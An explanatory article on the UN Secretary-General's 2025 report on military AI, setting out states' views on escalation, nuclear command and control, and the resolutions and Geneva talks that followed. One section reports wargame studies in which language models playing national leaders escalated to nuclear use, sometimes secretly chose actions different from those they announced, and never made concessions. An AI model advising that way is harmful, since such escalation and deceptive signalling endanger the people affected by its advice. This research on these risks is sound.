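# Escalation, nuclear command and other risks of military AI in the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report

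## What is the 2025 UN report, and whose views does it contain?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for much more than weapons, including sorting surveillance data, planning supplies, watching computer networks for intruders and suggesting targets or courses of action to commanders. In June 2025 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, published the organisation's first report on these uses and their consequences for international peace and security. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), document A/80/78, runs to 151 pages. Most of them reproduce written submissions giving the views of 31 states, the European Union and 18 other bodies, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and Microsoft.

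Five worries recur in the report. One is unintended escalation, in which a conflict starts or intensifies without any government deciding that it should. Another concerns nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state receives warning of an attack, decides what to do and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Governments also worry about decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers targets or options to a human who decides. The other two worries are that AI may be biased or unreliable, and that it may be used for cyberattacks and disinformation. The main text of the report does little to show who holds each worry.

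### How the report came about

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, first considered military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Governments had already discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the United States had led a political declaration on the same theme in 2023. Within the UN, diplomats had spent a decade on the narrower subject of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated.

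In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea took the wider subject of military AI to the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that handles disarmament and international security. Their draft resolution listed an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the possible dangers. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239.

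In that resolution the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to retirement. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Because of this restriction, and because governments had already had a chance to write about autonomous weapons for a separate UN exercise in 2024, the 2025 submissions are a poor guide to how much they fear those weapons. Several states still wrote that any discussion of military AI should cover them.

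UNODA sent out the request on 12 February 2025 and set a deadline of 11 April. It posted late responses on its website but did not include them in the annexes.

### Three texts in one document

Paragraphs 4 to 54 of the report summarise what states wrote. UN officials condensed roughly eighty pages of government submissions into about nine. The summary covers only the views of states; those of the Red Cross, universities, campaign groups and Microsoft appear in the annexes.

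Paragraphs 55 to 66 contain Guterres's own conclusions, which do not bind any government. When he calls machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", he is giving his own judgement, which cannot be attributed to the 31 states. The rest of the document consists of annexes containing the submissions.

The summary is the easiest of the three to read but also the easiest to misuse, because it does not name the states whose views it reports. It uses "several States", "many States", "numerous States" and "some States" without defining them, and often does not say who holds a view at all. In the first sentence of paragraph 17, the main passage on escalation, "several States" note that military AI could pose challenges to peace. The next sentence, on miscalculation and unintended escalation, is not attributed to anyone, so readers cannot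 tell how many governments raised the point.

The same difficulty affects disagreements. According to paragraph 54, "several States" suggested a dedicated UN process on military AI, such as an open-ended working group. The paragraph also records the view that a new process would be inappropriate for now, but doesn't indicate how many governments held it. The drafters probably wrote this way for diplomatic reasons. They offered the summary "without prejudice" to individual positions, and ranking or counting governments would have led to disputes over the numbers. But readers cannot use the summary to measure how widely states share a concern.

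The annexes help because they give governments' views under their own names and in their own words. But it is still hard to tell why a state left a topic out. The Assembly had asked an open question about opportunities and challenges, so a state that wrote nothing about nuclear command may be unworried, may think the matter is one for nuclear powers, or may have kept its reply short.

The table sets the summary's treatment of each risk beside Guterres's conclusions and one submission, Argentina's, which is under two pages long.

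| Risk | Summary of states' views | Guterres's conclusions | Argentina's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended escalation | Paras. 16–17: less time to decide, miscalculation, technical failure, lower threshold for force | Not mentioned | Lower threshold for force; less time for human decisions |
| AI in nuclear command | Para. 24: importance of human control; concern about AI in command systems | Para. 59: humans, not machines, should decide on nuclear use | Not mentioned |
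| AI support in targeting | Paras. 16 and 19: excessive trust in AI, errors in selecting targets | Para. 58: human control; hostilities in densely populated areas | Humans must keep control of critical decisions |
| Bias and unreliability | Paras. 19–20: biased data, malfunctions, systems nobody can explain | Not mentioned as a risk; para. 56 credits AI with reducing human error | Algorithmic bias that goes undetected |
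| Cyber and information operations | Para. 23: attacks on critical infrastructure, deepfakes, election interference | Not mentioned | Common standards needed, especially for cyberdefence |

Guterres's conclusions, in the last three pages of the main text, clearly focus on different dangers from the summary in the first nine. He emphasizes accountability, nuclear decisions, chemical and biological weapons, and the movement of civilian AI into military use. He does not mention cyberattacks, disinformation or escalation, although the summary's passage on international peace and security begins with states' worries about escalation.

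Argentina's submission lists risks in bullet points, without an example or argument for any of them. The list is good evidence of what the Argentine government was prepared to say in April 2025, but it is no evidence that the risks are large or that the mechanisms work as described. Many claims in the summary have the same limitation, because the Assembly asked for views and did not commission research.

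### Who wrote, and who did not

Thirty-one states is about one in six of the UN's members. Fifteen of them are European:

- **Europe:** Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- **Asia and the Middle East:** China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea.
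- **Latin America:** Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru.
- **Africa:** Egypt.
- **Oceania:** New Zealand.

A phrase like "several States" therefore refers to members of a group that is half European and includes only one African government. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights sent a submission, but as a regional organisation, so its views appear only in the annexes. Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Canada and Australia are not on the list.

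The nuclear-armed states are much better represented. Seven of the nine submitted views: China, France, India, Israel (which has never publicly confirmed that it has nuclear weapons), Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States and North Korea did not. The US absence is the greater loss for readers because US forces have gone far in using AI and Washington had led much of the earlier diplomacy. The report lists the US-led political declaration among existing initiatives but contains no US account of the risks.

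Turnout was also low by the UN's own standards. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that 73 states sent views for the 2024 exercise on autonomous weapons. They take the difference as a sign that states have a stronger capacity to address that subject, or at least more developed positions on it. That seems right, though it leaves open which of the two it is. Governments had been arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva for ten years, and for many foreign ministries the 2025 request may have been the first time anyone had asked them for a position on the rest of military AI. (The chapter counts 49 submissions in all; the report's table of contents lists 50.)

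The 18 other bodies lean towards critics of military AI. Twelve are civil society groups, including Stop Killer Robots and its youth network, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Three are research bodies or academic groups. Microsoft is the only company, although Guterres observes that the private sector largely drives innovation in AI and that much of the expertise is outside governments. No arms manufacturer or specialist AI laboratory took part.

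### What states did with it

Guterres ended the report by recommending, in paragraph 66, that states use the Assembly's next session to take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The states agreed to a three-day meeting.

The Netherlands and South Korea again supplied the draft resolution. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation welcomed the report and cited the previous year's strong support when it introduced the draft in the First Committee. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. At the same meeting, the Assembly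 passed resolution 80/23, a separate text on AI in nuclear command, by a much narrower margin.

Support had hardly moved since 2024, but the opposition had changed. Israel, which says in its submission that it voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against its successor a year later. The United States made the same switch, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, which Klare (2025) wrote for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. The US delegation objected that the text risked starting a move towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution provided only for a meeting and a written summary of it, so the objection concerned where talks might lead. Klare connects it with President Trump's stated aim of American dominance in AI.

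Four of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom co-sponsored it, and China and India did not vote against it or abstain. Israel, Russia, Argentina and Iran had all sent submissions for the report, but Israel and Russia voted against discussing it further, and Argentina and Iran abstained.

Under the resolution, states were to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the report's observations and conclusions. According to the terms quoted by UNODA, they would meet once, for three days in 2026. The meeting would be open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry, and a factual summary would go to the First Committee afterwards. Bruun and colleagues see the decision as a step towards the process Guterres wanted, and suggest that states chose Geneva over New York partly because the long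 debate on autonomous weapons had built up expertise there.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The first session included an overview of the report, according to the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices and notes that the United States did not attend. Participants heard about Maven, an American system that US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

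Much of what participants said in Geneva matched the submissions. According to Klare, many participants warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for human judgement and so raise the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. Many speakers insisted that humans must take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported.

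The participants were far from agreeing on remedies. They considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected any binding measures. Participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months working out what to put to the Assembly in the autumn. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a July assessment published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the exchanges as a possible route to a more permanent forum but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make progress difficult.

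The same two sponsors introduced a third resolution in the autumn. According to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on the South Korean government's news site, the First Committee adopted it on 30 October 2026 with the support of 171 states. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which comes closer to the dedicated process of paragraph 66 than a single informal meeting did. The committee's vote is a recommendation, and the full Assembly takes the final decision. By 4 December the Assembly was already adopting security texts from that session, including a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026).

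## How could military AI cause an escalation that nobody intended?

Sixteen of the 31 states that sent views to the United Nations name escalation as a risk of military AI, though the summary does not attribute the point to any of them. Most mention it only briefly. Indonesia and Peru include it in a list, Germany mentions it only in connection with nuclear command, and France sees the danger in AI falling into "the wrong hands". A smaller number, including the Netherlands, Switzerland, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, explain how an escalation might happen. They describe quite different mechanisms, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

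### Less time to decide

Military planners often describe decisions as a repeating loop: observe what is happening, orient (work out what it means), decide what to do, and act. The faster side in a conflict can act before its opponent has understood the previous move. AI mainly speeds up the first two steps, because software can search images and intercepted signals much faster than analysts.

The Netherlands lists speed as one of the main military benefits of AI and also as a danger. The Dutch government argues that as the decision loop gets shorter, misperceptions may arise because the software's analysis does not match what armed forces intend. The European Union makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so the two submissions should probably be counted as one opinion. Pakistan adds that war at "machine speed" leaves diplomats fewer opportunities to intervene. The United Kingdom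 expects AI to "compress decision times dramatically" and thinks some situations may require responses at machine speed.

None of these governments explains why leaders would accept a shorter deadline when faster analysis could give them more time to think. The most likely reason is competition. Suppose one side cuts the time between spotting a missile battery and striking it from six hours to ten minutes. The other side now has ten minutes to move the battery, fire it or lose it, however slow its own software is. Its commanders will want authority to fire without first asking their government, and a call between foreign ministers that takes an afternoon to arrange will come too late. This reasoning applies strongly to weapons that an enemy can destroy quickly, but much less to decisions such as calling up reserves, where a government usually loses little by waiting a day.

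### Misread intentions

Switzerland gives one of the few worked examples in the United Nations report, in a single sentence. An AI system monitoring an opponent misclassifies routine troop movements as hostile because its data are flawed, and the mistake prompts pre-emptive action.

Such a system would learn from past movements which patterns tend to come before an attack. Attacks are rare, so it has few examples to learn from, and the opponent may have changed its habits since. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the software is very accurate. Suppose that 100 of an army's 100,000 movements are real preparations for an attack, and that the software classifies 99% of both real preparations and harmless movements correctly. It detects 99 of the 100 real preparations, but it also raises an alarm over 999 of the 99,900 harmless movements. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms,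 or 9%, are real. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a system looks for something very uncommon. An officer who knows only that the system is "99% accurate" may conclude from an alarm that an attack is almost certain, instead of treating it as a reason to look again.

If the government believes the alarm, it may put its own forces on alert. The opponent, which was only holding an exercise, sees this and puts its forces on alert too. The opponent is now preparing for war, so the next alarm is correct. The original error becomes hard to discover because later evidence seems to confirm the first alarm. The conflict has grown without anyone taking the pre-emptive action in the Swiss example.

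Switzerland also says that if software recommends an aggressive move in a fast-moving crisis without giving clear reasons, the commander may follow it blindly or "waste critical time questioning it".

The United Kingdom worries about how an opponent would interpret the actions of military AI. Governments normally assume that a military move is deliberate. If a drone crosses a border because its navigation software has failed, the government on the other side cannot know that nobody ordered it. An explanation may not help much, since a state that had sent the drone deliberately would also blame a malfunction. This is presumably why the British government suggests new communication channels and transparency mechanisms, which would have to be in place before the incident to help.

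### A lower threshold for force, and an advantage for the attacker

Argentina, Greece and Pakistan warn that AI could lower the threshold for using force. Pakistan points to the appeal of greater efficiency and the race for a decisive advantage, while Greece stresses that uncrewed systems are replacing people on the battlefield. Greece's point implies that leaders who don't have to weigh the deaths of soldiers or pilots will approve missions they would once have considered too risky. More missions mean more encounters with opposing forces, any of which can go wrong.

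If a government uses force more often because uncrewed systems put fewer of its personnel at risk, it has chosen to do so, and only what happens afterwards is unintended. A state that loses a drone also has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew, so uncrewed systems could cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. The submissions contain no evidence about which effect is larger. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom also count the reduced danger to military personnel as one of AI's benefits.

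The Netherlands is the only state to argue that AI could favour the attacker. It says that new applications appear so quickly that armed forces struggle to develop defences against them. If a government doubts that its defences will hold, striking first looks more attractive because waiting is dangerous. Its opponent has the same motive to act quickly. The argument depends on defenders adapting more slowly than attackers, and the Dutch government gives no example of this. Finland says that a technological edge can make up for smaller numbers, which suggests that AI might instead help a small country to deter a large neighbour.

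### Cyberattacks and disinformation

A state that uses AI to attack computer networks or spread false information intends some harm, but may not intend a war. Norway warns that highly automated responses to cyberattacks may cause "unintended responses and rapid escalation", particularly when no human checks them. Mexico has a similar concern about automated offensive operations without adequate oversight.

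Defensive software could detect an intrusion, trace it to a foreign network and strike back within seconds. Intruders often work through computers that belong to someone else, so the counterattack may hit a country that had nothing to do with the intrusion. If that country's defences also respond automatically, the two governments could be in a conflict before an official in either has read the first alert. One safeguard is to let software block intruders on its own but require a person to approve any action inside another network, though this would slow the counterattack.

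Austria expects the number of attackers to grow, because large language models (the software behind chatbots) let people create malware without much programming skill. Finland says that AI makes cyberattacks "more targeted and effective", and that constant hostile operations blur the boundary between war and peace. More attackers would make a crisis harder to manage, because a government whose power grid fails during a confrontation will naturally suspect its opponent, even if a criminal group is responsible. But Austria also notes that defenders already use AI widely to detect intrusions, and it does not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

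Austria argues that the number and skill of human operators no longer limit how much disinformation a campaign can produce, and that networks of automated accounts can create the impression that public opinion is changing. Greece mentions disinformation's effects on elections and on trust in peacekeeping missions. Serbia thinks disinformation could start conflicts as well as worsen them. For example, a fake video of an atrocity might cause so much anger that compromise would become too politically risky for leaders who wanted it.

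The Netherlands is more concerned about trust. It argues that disinformation and automated cyberattacks could make armed forces doubt their own lines of communication, and could damage relations between states already close to conflict. This may be the more serious danger, because a state can explain an accident or give notice of an exercise only if the other side believes the message is genuine.

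### The argument that AI could calm a crisis

Several governments that warn about escalation also think AI could help prevent it. Austria writes that better information from AI could help political and military leaders de-escalate. It also says AI could help verify arms control agreements by recognising tanks, missiles and troop movements in satellite images, making each party more confident that the others are complying. South Korea says that better analysis of other states' behaviour could reduce miscalculation, misunderstanding and unintended escalation, but in the same submission to the United Nations it warns that flaws in AI systems and overreliance on them could increase nearly the same dangers. Switzerland lists early warning and predictive analysis as possible aids to de-escalation.

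The monitoring system Austria describes as helpful and the one Switzerland describes as dangerous could be the same software, so the circumstances in which people use it matter a great deal. Officials checking compliance with a treaty usually have weeks to examine a suspicious image, and they can ask the other party about it. In a crisis, one side receives the warning in secret, has little time to check it and may suffer badly if it ignores a real attack. The argument that monitoring calms tensions is therefore fairly convincing when the monitoring is slow and both sides can see the results, but much less so for a private alarm that requires a quick response.

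Russia's submission does not discuss escalation. Russia expects AI to make unintentional strikes on civilians rarer by improving accuracy and reducing operators' mistakes, and it sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. The submissions from India, Iran, Israel and Italy do not discuss escalation either, so no government in the report directly argues that the danger is exaggerated.

### Language models in simulated crises

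The states cite no experiments in support of these mechanisms, but researchers have run some, mostly by having language models play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which five models managed a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. The paper also describes tests in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests the choice of model matters.

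*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

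The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Most of this escalation was deliberate, but the simulation also included accidents, which are closer to what the states mean by unintended escalation. It occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew about the change. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. They produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. These two wars illustrate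 the British concern about opaque behaviour, though GPT-5.2's own choices were already close to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Some players tried to take advantage of their accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably.

The models also misjudged each other by relying on past behaviour. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, citing its record of making threats it did not fully carry out, and GPT-5.2 then launched a devastating attack on it. Switzerland fears that monitoring systems will make errors in the same way, although its example is of a false alarm rather than a missed threat.

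GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline limited the number of turns left in the game, not the time the model had to think. The result therefore shows what GPT-5.2 did when it had a last chance to avoid defeat, and doesn't show whether faster decisions cause escalation. Payne also cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story.

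In 21 games, none of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. This may be the most troubling finding for anyone who might ask a model for advice. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The design probably encouraged some of this. Every game ended with a clear winner, one scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not return, and the briefing for one of the leaders described an unpredictable character. The sample is also small. Each model played a side only 14 times, so each appearance accounts for seven percentage points in the table. The tournament included no human players, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States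 and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Together these experiments are good evidence that a language model can recommend dangerous escalation and that its behaviour can change sharply with the scenario. We cannot infer from them how likely a real war is, or whether a president would follow the advice.

### Advice on whether to go to war

Toni Erskine led a research project on that last question at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. The project's submission to the United Nations concerns AI "in the war-room", where leaders decide whether to use force. The researchers argue that most discussion of military AI has neglected this decision and focused on the battlefield.

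The researchers expect AI to displace some human judgement even if a person formally makes the decision. Leaders may accept the software's output too readily and let their own expertise decline. They may also feel less responsible for a war that a machine recommended, and so show less restraint. If nobody can explain the recommendation, citizens and other governments will find it hard to accept the decision as legitimate. The researchers also say that two AI systems on opposing sides could interact in a way that neither side's designers intended, a possibility that the states largely overlook.

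The project recommends a ban on automating the decision to resort to force. It also recommends that governments keep experts among the people who decide, and get officials used to questioning AI output before a crisis begins. The submission summarizes its recommendations and refers readers elsewhere for the research, so it supports these proposals mostly by argument.

The researchers also suggest exploring whether AI could help leaders recognise that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Payne's games offer mixed evidence. In one, Claude observed that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still launched an expanded nuclear campaign.

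## What do states say about AI in nuclear command, and what have they agreed?

Nearly all the governments that have taken a public position on AI in nuclear command agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They agree much less about the sensors, software and advisers that person would rely on to judge whether an attack is under way. Eleven of the 31 states in the United Nations report mention AI's role in controlling or using nuclear weapons, most in a sentence or two. Only two of the eleven, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons.

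### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a chain of steps. Suppose a state's satellites detect heat that looks like missile launches, and its radars seem to show missiles heading towards it. Analysts compare the readings with the opponent's recent behaviour. Officers judge whether the warning is genuine, then brief the leader and present possible responses. If the leader orders a strike, the order travels in code over protected links to crews at missile sites, in submarines or in aircraft. The crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out, and the weapon then has to reach its target.

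AI could help at each of these points. It could distinguish a missile launch from other sources of heat, detect unusual activity at an enemy base, draw up responses, route an order around a damaged link or guide a missile in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so software that saves five minutes is attractive.

A rule that a human must decide whether to launch covers only one step in this process. A leader might hear that software has detected 40 missiles with 97% confidence, that they will land in 12 minutes, and that there are three prepared responses. The leader can reject all three, but the software has already determined whether there seems to be an attack, how certain it looks and what the options are, and nobody has time to check.

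In September 1983 the Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a pledge to keep the launch decision human would not require a state to keep a person in his job.

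Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explain why AI would be hard to trust in this setting. A system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. (No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so developers have to invent every example of an attack.) An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and the system's owner might not find out until a crisis. Operators under pressure may rely on the machine too much because its advice seems more objective than a colleague's.

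*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Indian think tank ORF, gives a reason to use AI anyway. More accurate processing could reduce false alarms and so might prevent an accidental launch. This is plausible for the kind of error Petrov caught, since warning satellites record sunlight on clouds all the time and software could learn to discount it. It is much harder to show that the same software would recognise a real attack.

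The largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia, are all interested in using AI for early warning, command and targeting, according to a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network that Patil and Rawat reproduce. Saltini studied discussions of the subject in each country. The American discussion includes decision-support software to make nuclear command more resilient, and the Chinese one includes missile guidance. Russian sources describe AI as already supporting day-to-day decisions and the management of combat operations, and as useful for planning retaliation. Most of these uses come before the launch decision. The discussions are good evidence of what the three countries want, but weaker evidence of what they have installed.

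### Pakistan's case

Pakistan gives nuclear weapons more space than any other state in the report and puts them first among its concerns. Under deterrence, each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. Pakistan says that this relies on "human rationality, perception and political decision-making", and that AI in nuclear command could remove or weaken all three. It warns that this could lead to automated or accidental escalation, and that a conflict could also begin because an early-warning system malfunctions or an enemy manipulates it.

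Pakistan also worries about AI in conventional forces, which can become entangled with nuclear forces when both depend on the same bases, missiles or radars. It argues that automated responses in a crisis would worsen this entanglement, and that without human control the size and length of a conflict would be hard to limit. Pakistan gives no example, but targeting software might select a radar because it directs air defences. If the radar also watches for nuclear missiles, the government that loses it may conclude that its opponent is blinding it before a nuclear strike.

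Pakistan's third argument concerns surveillance. A state that wants to disarm a nuclear opponent with a first strike has to find the opponent's weapons, including those on trucks and submarines. Pakistan fears that AI will create "a false sense of confidence" that this is possible. For example, if a hypothetical opponent has 50 mobile launchers and software has a 98% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Almost two times out of three, at least one launcher would be missed and could be used to retaliate. A leader who hears only the 98% figure could easily overestimate the chance of finding every launcher.

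The software can do harm even if nobody acts on it. A government that thinks its launchers are visible may scatter them in a crisis or give local commanders authority to fire them, and either step makes an unauthorised launch more likely. A pledge of human control would not prevent this, because humans would be making these decisions. For that reason, the surveillance argument is the most important part of Pakistan's submission, and no other state in the report raises it.

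Pakistan doesn't name India, but its argument suits a country whose main rival has larger conventional forces and more money for satellites. The submission is dated 9 April 2025, about a month before the two countries fought for four days. The argument applies to any state with a small arsenal, so Pakistan's interest is no reason to dismiss it.

Pakistan proposes three measures:

- a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and not to replace human judgement in them
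- a ban on using AI to manipulate the data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems
- limits on deploying and using AI capabilities that can initiate pre-emptive strikes and add to nuclear risks

The first resembles pledges that other nuclear powers have made. The second would be valuable but difficult to check, since a spy who has broken into a network to read data can often alter it too. The effect of the third depends on which capabilities it would limit, and Pakistan does not list them. Satellites and image-recognition software that could find missile launchers also have many ordinary military uses.

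Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to take up these measures, and proposed a new agenda item there in 2023. The Conference decides by consensus, which Pakistan values because it protects every state's vital interests. Consensus also lets any member block an agreement, and the Conference has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s.

### The other submissions, and the silences

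Greece calls AI in nuclear command "one of the most alarming challenges" in the field. It wants protection against cyberattack and human oversight of both decisions about nuclear deterrence and the protocols that come before use. Of the non-nuclear states, it comes closest to describing the problem of AI in these earlier steps. Germany says more cautiously that AI in nuclear command "might" have serious consequences for stability or escalation, that the debate is still at an early stage, and that AI may also help to contain the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It held a conference on the subject in Berlin in June 2024.

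Indonesia considers any use or threat of nuclear weapons illegal, and argues that AI increases the risk of intentional, inadvertent and accidental use. It therefore asks nuclear-armed states to reconsider their dependence on these weapons as well as to keep control of them. Egypt mentions the "unknown risks" of more autonomous nuclear weapons, and Peru says that AI's implications for nuclear weapons make meaningful human control more important, but neither explains further.

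Five of the seven nuclear-armed states that sent submissions (China, France, India, Israel and Russia) do not mention nuclear command. The United Kingdom mentions it in one sentence near the end of its submission, promising to maintain "human political control of its nuclear weapons" at all times.

These silences probably have different causes. France had made a public pledge in 2022 and China in 2024, so both already had positions. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain how it controls them. In its submission, India calls for human judgement and oversight in military AI generally. Patil and Rawat see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because politicians keep firm control of the weapons and the country's defence AI industry is young. They still want India to upgrade its command system so that it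 can survive an attack. Russia, in its submission, insists on human responsibility for decisions to use force but says that states should choose their own form of control.

### How much each pledge covers

At the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American, British and French governments made the broadest pledge by nuclear-armed states. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Japan's submission welcomes this pledge and calls on China and Russia, the other nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, to follow it. Chile and South Korea state their own positions in almost the same wording as the pledge.

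The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise back to warning and advice. How far back depends on which actions are "critical", which the three governments did not specify. They could argue that using software to sort satellite images is not critical as long as an officer sees the result.

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not joined the 2022 promise, so this was a wider commitment, but it covers only the final decision, not the steps leading up to it.

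The General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

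| Formula | What humans must control | Warning and advice to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | All actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Covered where critical, which the three states did not define |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Indonesia and New Zealand, 2025 | Nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, under "meaningful human control" | Not mentioned |
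| Guterres, paragraph 59 of the report, 2025 | Any decision on nuclear use | Not covered |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Covered, though "control and oversight" has no definition |

None of these formulas forbids AI in nuclear command. Even resolution 80/23 refers to systems "that integrate" it. The formulas also don't specify what humans must do, such as how many people must confirm a warning or whether they must have evidence that did not pass through the same software as the warning. Indonesia's submission uses the phrase "meaningful human control" but says states still need to agree on what it means in practice.

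Compliance would be even harder to check, because states keep these systems secret and an inspector who saw an officer at a desk would learn little about whether the officer ever overruled the machine. Patil and Rawat report that non-nuclear states consider this difficulty dangerous in itself, because rivals who can't tell how much the other side has automated may assume the worst.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

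Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft on 16 October 2025, according to the United Nations catalogue. Six months earlier, Austria, El Salvador and Mexico had sent views for the Secretary-General's report without mentioning nuclear command. Chile and Indonesia, which had mentioned it, joined as sponsors later. The original six sponsors all belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects.

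Klare calls the draft the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The First Committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

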